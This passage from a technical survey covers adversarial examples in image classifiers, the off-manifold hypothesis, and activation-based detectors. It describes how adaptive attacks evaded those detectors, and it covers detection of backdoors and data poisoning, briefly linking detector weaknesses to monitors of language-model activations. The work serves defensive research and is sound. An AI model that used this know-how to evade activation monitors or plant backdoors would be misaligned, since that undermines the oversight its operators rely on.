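One explanation for adversarial examples is that the attacker pushes an image off the surface of natural images, often with a change too small for people to notice. Training constrains the classifier only on that surface, so its output just off it can be almost anything. If this is right, adversarial examples are a kind of OOD input, and a distance detector has a reasonable chance of catching them.

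### Inputs and activations

The hypothesis is about the manifold of inputs, but a distance detector measures distance from the manifold of activations. An input on the data manifold has an activation on the activation manifold at every layer. But an input off the data manifold can also have a normal activation, because of feature collapse.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built inputs of roughly this kind by changing the pixels of a training image until its activation in the second-to-last layer nearly matched that of an unrelated image. With an ordinary classifier, the result still looked more like the starting image. A picture of a dog can therefore have nearly the same activation as a picture of a truck, and a detector at that layer would score it as an ordinary truck.

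*GeoDetect* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence for the image model CLIP. Compared with clean images, adversarial images produced CLIP activations with more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use, and residual and Mahalanobis scores emphasise those directions. This is compatible with the finding of Ilyas and colleagues, who deliberately matched a normal activation, because an attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to do so.

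### The argument from spare dimensions

Suppose natural inputs have two coordinates, the second is always zero, and the class depends on the sign of the first. A linear classifier computes x₁ + wx₂. Because x₂ is zero in every training example, w keeps its random starting value. If that value is 50, the classifier makes no mistakes on natural inputs, but the point (1, 0) is only 0.02 from the decision boundary, compared with 1 along the line of natural data.

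In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) develop this idea for curved manifolds. The codimension is the dimension of the whole space minus that of the manifold, and a higher codimension gives an attacker more directions for moving off the manifold. To resist every change of length up to ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, even if the manifold has very few. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in some simple settings, training on altered copies of the data can't cover the tube with a realistic number of examples.

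### Measuring the departure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold, using images whose manifold was known. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and similar changes, and searched for the image on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image almost perpendicularly away from the manifold. They found the same with handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold by a flat subspace through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

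This is good evidence that the examples leave the manifold, but it doesn't show that the classifier is especially weak in those directions, because nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. A random change to a 784-pixel image has, on average, only 6% of its squared length within a given 50-dimensional subspace.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) make a stronger claim in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They picture natural images as a flat sheet halfway up a room. In their model, the decision boundary between cats and dogs moves close to the whole sheet early in training, then develops shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the dogs, rather than forming the vertical wall we might expect. A cat then needs to move only slightly downwards, off the sheet, to be classified as a dog. This would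 explain why adversarial changes are so small and look like noise rather than like a dog. Small networks trained on two- and three-dimensional data did develop such boundaries.

For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders. They measured the ratio of an adversarial change's length to the length of its component along the manifold, and how much farther an attack had to go when restricted to the manifold. The first column of numbers gives the ratio expected for a random direction, √(n/k) for a k-dimensional manifold in n dimensions.

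| Dataset | Random direction | Whole change relative to on-manifold part | On-manifold distance relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

On-manifold attacks had to go 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as unrestricted ones, while attacks restricted to off-manifold directions went at most 3% farther. Restricting attacks to the same number of random directions would give similar figures. If a classifier is roughly linear near an image, limiting an attack to k random directions out of n lengthens it by about √(n/k), and only the CIFAR-10 result exceeds that value. The results fit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's simpler explanation, that far more directions lead off the manifold than along it. They give little support to the idea that training makes networks especially sensitive in off-manifold directions.

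### Errors on two spheres

The best-known counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. Its data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on another 20 million.

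They then attacked the network without leaving the manifold. Each step moved a point in the direction that most increased the network's loss, then rescaled it to its original distance from the centre. Errors on the inner sphere were on average 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that this doesn't require an unusual network. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

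$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest away on average when they form a cap around one pole, but in high dimensions most of a sphere lies close to its equator, and even a tiny cap extends nearly that far. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10 and a rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Reducing errors by a factor of 100,000 thus little more than doubles the distance.

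This refutes the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but it is weaker evidence about images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled, and that a classifier can be right at every point on a manifold and still make errors just off it. Gilmer and colleagues' results partly support this, since a simpler network learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data but not from a million points. Each sphere also has 499 dimensions, so only one direction leads off its surface, whereas thousands lead off the image manifold.

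Gilmer and colleagues are also cautious about images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay 6.59 away on average. The errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as they are.

### On-manifold attacks on images

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold of images. They trained a generative model for each class, converted an image to the model's internal code, and changed the code until the decoded image fooled the classifier. The decoded images differed from the originals in meaningful ways, such as an 8 without its tail. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they became rarer as the classifier's test error fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly depended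 on test error. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, which more training data can reduce.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found on-manifold attacks highly effective on larger datasets. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks and of adversarially trained networks, whose training data includes adversarial examples.

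| Network | No attack | Attack on pixels | Attack through a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Adversarial training on pixel changes evidently gives little protection against attacks that change the code. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a small change in the code can produce an image far from the original.

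A second experiment avoided this problem by limiting the length of the change. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, attacks within the 500 directions of highest variance reduced accuracy to 12%, while attacks within the 500 directions of lowest variance reduced it to 22%. This counts against the view that a network is weakest in directions where the data barely vary. However, a 500-dimensional flat subspace contains many unnatural images, so these attacks may still have left the manifold.

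### Predictive features that people don't notice

Ilyas and colleagues offer a different explanation, that networks use real patterns in the data which are too faint for people to see. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0,$$

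where δ ranges over the changes an attacker may make. Training for accuracy rewards any useful feature, robust or not.

To test this, they altered each training image slightly until a classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still classified ordinary test images well, so the alterations must have contained information about the real classes.

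Later work disputes how useful these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether a network can learn good representations from them alone. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) cites findings that the features work poorly in self-supervised and transfer learning. Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment geometrically, without relying on these features.

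Even if Ilyas and colleagues are right that adversarial examples exploit predictive features, those examples may still lie off the manifold. Suppose cats have one faint texture and dogs another. An attacker who adds the cat texture to an image of a dog uses a predictive feature, but no natural image combines that texture with the shape of a dog. Their explanation conflicts mainly with the idea that the classifier behaves arbitrarily off the manifold.

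### Why natural images can't settle the question

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural images, so any judgement that an example lies off it depends on the model used to approximate it. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that lenses and image compression also leave small artefacts, so a faint change may be natural. The approximation error can also be much larger than the adversarial changes. Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder reproduced natural images with an average error of 7.88, while the adversarial changes had a length of about 0.3, so the researchers used the autoencoder only to estimate the manifold's direction near each image.

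Kindermans and Staats avoided the problem by drawing curves from a known formula and training a network to recognise which ones cross themselves. The formula let them move along the manifold and recompute the correct label after every change. They trained on 66 million images of 60 × 60 pixels.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| Most effective on-manifold attack | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack of length 0.15 | 12.86% |
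| Same pixel attack, after training with random noise | 92.84% |

The random noise in the last row effectively thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Most of the vulnerability then disappears, as the hypothesis predicts. Most of the remaining on-manifold errors were on difficult curves, close to the true boundary between the classes.

At 120 × 120 pixels, the most effective on-manifold attack reduced accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%, but the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. This fits the codimension argument, because the extra pixels add directions off the manifold without making the curves more varied. This result is the clearest evidence for the hypothesis, though it comes from clean, synthetic data with far more examples than ImageNet has.

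### Recent measurements of the surrounding space

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how many directions lead to an error within a short distance. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the study searched for the closest decision boundary, then repeated the search to find 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was usually close in the directions between them too. This is evidence against an early idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets. If the manifold has about 20 dimensions, then on average at least 60% of the squared length of these directions must point off it. But estimates of 20 come from the nearest-neighbour methods that Schulte and Rügamer distrust, and a higher true dimension would weaken the inference.

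*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied all the images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. In a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Each class thus fills so much of the space that any image is close to some part of that class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes.

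Part of this relationship may come from the sampling method. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and change it until the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the resulting images keep nearly all the variation of the noise, so a class that is easy to reach automatically gets a high dimension. Their explanation implies that many errors lie off the manifold, but it doesn't rule out errors on it.

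### What this means for detection

Attacks usually search for a nearby error, and most nearby errors lie off the manifold because most directions lead off it. The fact that typical adversarial examples are off-manifold is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could find by searching along the manifold. Staying close to the manifold may also help an attack work against other networks. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that ordinary attacks drift into regions where they exploit quirks of one network, and then fail against others. It proposes pulling the images back towards the manifold, for example by resizing them.

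A distance detector does worst on adversarial examples that lie exactly on the manifold, because a natural input could produce the same activations. It can flag such an example only if inputs like it are rare, and it will then also flag harmless inputs of the same kind. Better training is a more promising way to fix the network's errors on these examples, although on the spheres even extremely accurate networks still had errors close to most points.

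Off-manifold examples are easier to detect in principle, but only if the detector approximates the manifold well enough and the chosen layer preserves their difference from normal inputs. Kindermans and Staats note that attackers defeated earlier defences based on generative models. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold rather than to the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off it.

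## Detecting adversarial inputs when the attacker knows the detector

In 2017 and 2018, researchers built several detectors for image classifiers to catch adversarial examples that lie off the manifold. These detectors worked well when the attacker ignored them, but much worse against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and takes it into account.

### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how densely the training activations crowd around a new one. Their detector uses the last hidden layer and looks only at training inputs of the class that the network predicts, so it compares an altered dog labelled "cat" with real cats. The anomaly score is

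$$S(x) = -\log\left[\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i:\,y_i=t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\right],$$

where t is the predicted class, N_t is its number of training inputs, and σ sets how quickly a training point's influence fades with distance. With σ = 1 and two training points at distances 1 and 2, the score is 1.6. If both are at distance 3, it is 9.

This score misses an adversarial example whose activation lands close to the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore also measured the network's uncertainty. They ran each image through the network 50 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and recorded how much the output varied. They combined the two scores with a logistic regression trained on examples of the attacks. Over several attacks, the combined detector's AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on house numbers and 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

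### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two inputs can be equally far from their neighbours even when those neighbours are arranged differently. If points are spread evenly in m dimensions, the number within a radius r of an input grows in proportion to r^m. Doubling the radius doubles the number of points on a line and quadruples it on a flat sheet. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) recovers m from this growth. If F(r) is the share of points within distance r of the input, LID is the limit of rF′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero, which equals m when F(r) is proportional to r^m.

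Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here are two examples with k = 4:

| Distances to the four neighbours | Estimated LID |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.69 |
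| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 5.84 |

The distance to the fourth neighbour is 1 in both cases, so a detector that uses only that distance can't tell them apart. Similarly, in an illustration by Ma and colleagues, a normal point with an LID of about 1.53 has the same kernel density as an adversarial point with an LID of about 4.36. They expect adversarial examples to have high LIDs because an attack can push an image in many directions off the manifold, to a place where its neighbours come from several regions.

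The full detector computes LID at every layer, using random samples of 100 normal images, and combines the values by logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC against the strongest attack Ma and colleagues tried was 0.989, compared with 0.938 for kernel density plus dropout. When trained on only the simplest attack, it still scored 0.933 against the strongest. Their own adaptive attack failed at least 95.7% of the time.

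### Deep k-nearest neighbours

An adversarial example usually starts out looking like its true class in the early layers and ends up looking like the wrong class in the last. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for this disagreement by finding the 75 nearest training inputs at each layer and checking their labels. For each possible label, the program does the following:

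1. Count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
2. Find the share of held-out normal inputs that had at least as many disagreeing neighbours for their true label.

The method predicts the label with the largest share and calls that share the prediction's credibility. Suppose a network has three layers, so an input has 225 neighbours, and 45 of them disagree with the predicted label. If 30 of 750 held-out inputs had 45 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 4%. One minus the credibility can serve as an anomaly score.

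This method recovered the correct label for many adversarial examples, because their neighbours in early layers often still belonged to the true class. Across three datasets and three attacks, the largest gain in accuracy was from 0.7% to 94.4%, and the smallest was from 6.5% to 13.6%. Most of the remaining wrong predictions had low credibility.

Papernot and McDaniel's own adaptive attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits and 70.0% of house numbers. They argue that these rates overstate the problem because the altered images had become ambiguous or looked like the wrong digit to people as well. They base this on looking at examples. If they are right, the rates reflect the size of the changes they allowed as much as the quality of the detector.

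### The re-evaluations

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including kernel density and dropout uncertainty. They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its fitted values, and attackers who knew both. Six detectors were much less effective than reported even against attackers who didn't know about them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. Attackers who knew both the design and the fitted values could evade all ten.

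The table gives some of these results for CIFAR-10, along with a later result for LID. The early PCA result comes from ImageNet.

| Detector | Early result | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | AUROC 0.855 (with dropout) | 80% of adversarial images had higher density than the originals | not needed |
| PCA of hidden layers, first stage | 80% recall, no false alarms | 56% recall, 40% false alarms | not needed |
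| Second network reading hidden layers | 99% recall | 81% recall, 28% false alarms | evaded |
| Dropout uncertainty | AUROC 0.855 (with density) | 95% recall | evaded in 98% of attempts |
| LID | AUROC 0.989 | accuracy 5% | not needed |

One of the other PCA detectors relied on adversarial MNIST images having unusually large components in the last principal directions of the pixels, where variance is lowest. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the images, where the pixels of real digits are nearly always zero. An attacker could avoid these large components by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared. A low-variance direction can therefore reveal an anomaly because of a quirk in how the dataset was prepared.

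Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that LID failed to detect adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence, even though the attack made no attempt to evade it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also found LID ineffective on adversarial examples made with a different network. Ma and colleagues had presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples rather than as a complete defence, and had warned that they used attacks with default settings and hadn't searched for the strongest ones. Still, the failure of their own adaptive attack turned out to be weak evidence that LID was hard to evade.

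By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, but this helped less than one might hope. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including some detectors, and circumvented them all. Most added no robustness. They needed no new techniques, which suggests that the researchers who proposed the defences could have found the same weaknesses.

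### What a detector changes for the attacker

Without a detector, the attacker needs an input close to the original that gets the wrong label. A detector adds the condition that the input's anomaly score must stay below a threshold. This stops the attack only if no nearby input both gets the wrong label and scores below the threshold, and the attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values in an image to find one.

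A simplified case shows how much the extra condition costs. Suppose the label and the anomaly score both respond linearly to small changes, and a change of length 1 is just enough to get the wrong label. Keeping the anomaly score constant as well takes a change of length

$$\frac{1}{\sin\theta},$$

where θ is the angle between the direction that most affects the label and the direction that most affects the score. At 30 degrees the change must be twice as long, and at 90 degrees the detector costs the attacker nothing. Two unrelated directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the extra length is below 1%. A detector therefore helps most if its score necessarily changes whenever the label does. Real scores aren't linear, but the example explains how a detector can catch nearly every ordinary attack and still be cheap to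 evade.

Most distance scores also help the attacker find such an input. Mahalanobis distance and kernel density change smoothly with the activation, so someone who can compute them can tell whether a small change makes the input look more normal. The designer could hide this information by making the score jumpy or random, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscating the gradients, but the harmful inputs would still exist. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge. Seven had obfuscated gradients, and they circumvented six of those completely and one partially.

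Two of the seven defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used generative models to move each image back towards the manifold before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%. They also found adversarial examples on the manifold of Defense-GAN's generative model, and even a perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged. Their attack on the actual, imperfect defence was less successful, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST.

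### Mahalanobis distance in 2026

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that people often couldn't recognise them, while a ResNet-18 still gave them their original, correct label with almost complete confidence. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, a Mahalanobis distance detector flagged 100% of these images when the attack didn't account for the detector and 0% when it did. Over a range of settings, the adaptive attack still kept the label on at least 99% of the images, with changes just as large.

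A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on data the attack hadn't used, also flagged none of the images. The attacker therefore needed to know the type of detector but not its exact mean and covariance.

These are not the usual small changes that cause a wrong label, so the fall to zero doesn't directly measure how well the detector catches those. The detector flagged 98% of ordinary adversarial examples made without regard to it. The fall to zero does show that a nearly unrecognisable image can still have an activation with a normal Mahalanobis distance.

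Borji also tested a version with a separate covariance for each class. When its threshold was set on the same data used to fit its Gaussians, it seemed to resist the adaptive attack, but its actual false alarm rate was 77%. With a threshold set on held-out data, it failed against the attack like the others. Researchers have found the same weakness in detectors that monitor language model activations.

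### Rules for testing a detector

The re-evaluations led to rules for testing detectors that require much more than an AUROC. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to use strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows the detector also fails, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. They also ask for recall at a 1% false alarm rate, because a single accuracy figure can look good even when the detector is useless.

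Athalye and colleagues add that a defence should come with a precise claim about what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change the input. Defenders should run the adaptive test after the design is final and run it again if the design changes. They suggest counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If one attack succeeds on half the images and another succeeds on the other half, accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but zero against an attacker who can try both.

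Researchers can also look for signs that their own attack is broken. One sign is that allowing much larger changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often, and another is that full knowledge of the network makes it less successful. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, and others began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list doesn't cover every case.

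Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic test can replace an attack designed for the particular defence. Many of the thirteen teams had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that worked against an earlier one, without adjusting the attack to fit. Designing an attack for each defence takes a lot of work, and the result is never final, because a single new attack can refute a claim of robustness no matter how many earlier attacks failed.

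### Detection is almost as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that being able to reject a suspicious input without identifying it gives a detector only a limited advantage over an ordinary classifier. Here, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a natural input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects.

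The theorem turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x′, the classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x′, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose x′ is within ε/2 of a natural input x on which the detector is robust. The search always finds something, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever input u it finds, the triangle inequality gives

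$$d(x,u) \le d(x,x') + d(x',u) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector is robust up to ε, so any input it accepts within that range must have the correct label. If the detector fails on a share β of natural inputs, the new classifier fails on at most the same share.

For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, a natural cat image is at 0, and the detector is robust up to distance 4. An attacker moves the image to 2, where the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 4, where every accepted input has the label "cat". By the same logic, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

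The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. If x′ is within ε of x, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is robust at x, so it labels the midpoint correctly, and the detector accepts x′ only if x′ has the same label. But the detector may also reject natural inputs on which the classifier isn't robust.

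Neither construction is practical, because the search covers every input in a high-dimensional ball. The theorem is more useful as a check on published results. If e is the error rate on normal images, F the false alarm rate and M the share of attacks missed, a detector's accuracy under attack is at least

$$1 - (e + F + M).$$

One 2021 detector for CIFAR-10 reported rates of 5%, 20% and 19% for changes of length up to 4, which implies an accuracy of at least 56%. The theorem implies that a classifier with the same accuracy must exist for changes of length 2. The best actual classifier reached 10%.

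Tramèr applied this check to fourteen detectors, and twelve implied classifiers far better than any then known. They included kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues:

| Detector | Data | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 43% | 36% |
| LID, Ma and colleagues | MNIST | 99% | 72% |
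| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 59% |

Most of these detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treats the results as if they held for every attack. The check therefore tests a stronger claim than some of the original papers made, but anyone who relies on the detector for security needs that claim to be true.

The theorem doesn't prove the twelve results wrong, because unlimited computing time might make robust classifiers much better. Tramèr doubts this, since lack of data seems to be the main obstacle and the construction uses no more data than the detector did. A detector can pass the check without being robust. One of the two that passed, by Roth and colleagues in 2019, was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. The proof also applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, and the usual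 measure for stickers placed on objects doesn't.

### Limited access and higher costs

Real attackers rarely know everything about a system, but hiding the detector alone gives little protection. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner evaded the kernel density detector equally well when the attacker had only a separate 5% of the training data to build a copy of it. Borji's result with separately fitted detectors also suggests this.

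Hiding the classifier from the attacker helps more. The average change needed to fool an unprotected MNIST classifier was 2.05 with full access and 5.1 without it. When Carlini and Wagner added a detector that treats adversarial examples as an extra class, the figure without access rose only 4%, to 5.3.

A detector can still make an attack harder. The table gives the average length of the change an attacker with full knowledge needs to make.

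| Detector | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Second network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, the changes needed to evade kernel density and dropout were close to the point where people notice them, but on CIFAR-10 they remained invisible even after the fivefold increase. Extra computing time is weaker protection, and Athalye and colleagues don't count it as robustness. A service could penalize failed attempts by closing accounts after a few flagged inputs, but these re-evaluations didn't test that.

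### Randomised and certified detectors

Randomized defences have had mixed results. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken, and the most promising direction for further work. It still caught 60% of adversarial examples under their first adaptive attack, and they needed a better-designed attack to evade it. But Athalye and colleagues later cut accuracy to 0% on two classifiers that relied on randomness. Popovic and colleagues find that defences based on random noise often seem robust mainly because the noise disrupts the attacker's search.

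Certified detectors come with a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can succeed, so a better attack within that limit can't refute them. But the proof covers few images. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range, and 32% at 16/255. Certified classifiers reached 39% and 33% when pixels could change by half as much, which is close to what Tramèr's theorem predicts.

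A certificate also does not cover larger changes, which may still be hard to see. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that broke certified defences. Only certification currently gives a firm guarantee against an attacker who knows the detector, and on CIFAR-10 it protects well under half of the images.

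## Backdoors and unusual internal processing

A backdoor attack tampers with a model's training, whereas an adversarial attack changes an input to a finished model. For example, someone might add pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to a street-sign classifier's training set and label them as speed limit signs. The trained classifier labels ordinary signs correctly, so normal testing doesn't reveal the backdoor, but it mistakes any stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit sign.

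A defender can search the training set for poisoned examples, hundreds of which may share the same trigger, or monitor the trained model at run time and flag inputs that contain the trigger. Run-time inputs arrive one at a time, so the defender has no group of triggered inputs to compare, but can collect trusted inputs as a reference set.

### Poisoned examples in a training set

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers with triggers as small as one pixel. Adding 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 could make the network assign over 90% of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92%.

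Their detector works because the trigger predicts the attacker's label so well. The network learns to respond strongly to it, which moves the poisoned activations away from the clean ones in a shared direction. If a share ε of a class is poisoned and Δ is the difference between the poisoned and clean means, the covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

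The last term adds variance only along Δ. Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, 5% of the class is poisoned, and the means are 6 units apart. The variance along Δ is then 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71, so the direction with the most variance points towards the poison. The method uses this as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each class, compute the activations and subtract their mean.
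3. Find the direction of greatest variance, and score each example by its squared component along it.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned.
5. Train a new network on the rest.

In the example, clean images score about 1.1 on average and poisoned ones about 33.5. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the fraction of images that are poisoned. The means must therefore be about 11σ apart at 5% poison and 24σ apart at 1%. Real data may need less separation, because the proof covers every distribution with that variance. Rare poison is still harder to find because it adds less variance.

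With 500 poisoned images, the removal step left at most seven in any of the main experiments. With 250, it left as many as 57, in a run where the backdoor had worked on only 74% of triggered images. Retraining still cut the attack's success rate in that run to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method failed on raw pixels because ordinary images vary too much for the trigger to stand out.

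The score only ranks examples within a class, so the defender can't use it to determine whether the class contains any poison. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned. CIFAR-10 classifiers lost almost no accuracy from the removal, but it could do more harm if the removed examples were rare and important.

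### Clustering and its failures

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) starts from the observation that a network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. A clean example labeled "speed limit" has the features of a speed-limit sign, while a poisoned one has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. The method takes the last hidden layer's activations for one class, reduces them to ten dimensions, and splits them into two clusters.

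On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the activations separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the pixels. The method also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They suggest this is because the network had to learn how those digits differ from the ones used as poison, but not how they differ from each other.

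Clustering always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one is poisoned. Clean classes usually split into groups of similar size, while a class with 15% poison split into 15% and 85%. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters are separated, was less reliable because clean classes scored as high as 0.11 and poisoned ones as low as 0.09. The best check was to train another network without the suspicious cluster and see how it classified the removed examples. If it classified most of the images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, the cluster was probably poisoned.

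The method does worse when the activations don't form separate groups. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as an example. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the method on triggers that work in unpoisoned networks. Sets with and without triggered images had overlapping silhouette scores, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with triggered images.

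Spectral signatures have a different weakness. They detect poison only if it creates the direction of greatest variance. Suppose clean activations have variances of 4 and 0.04 along two axes, and 5% of the class is poisoned, with a mean 1.5 units away along the narrow axis. The poison raises the variance along that axis only to 0.15, so the method picks the wide axis and misses the poison.

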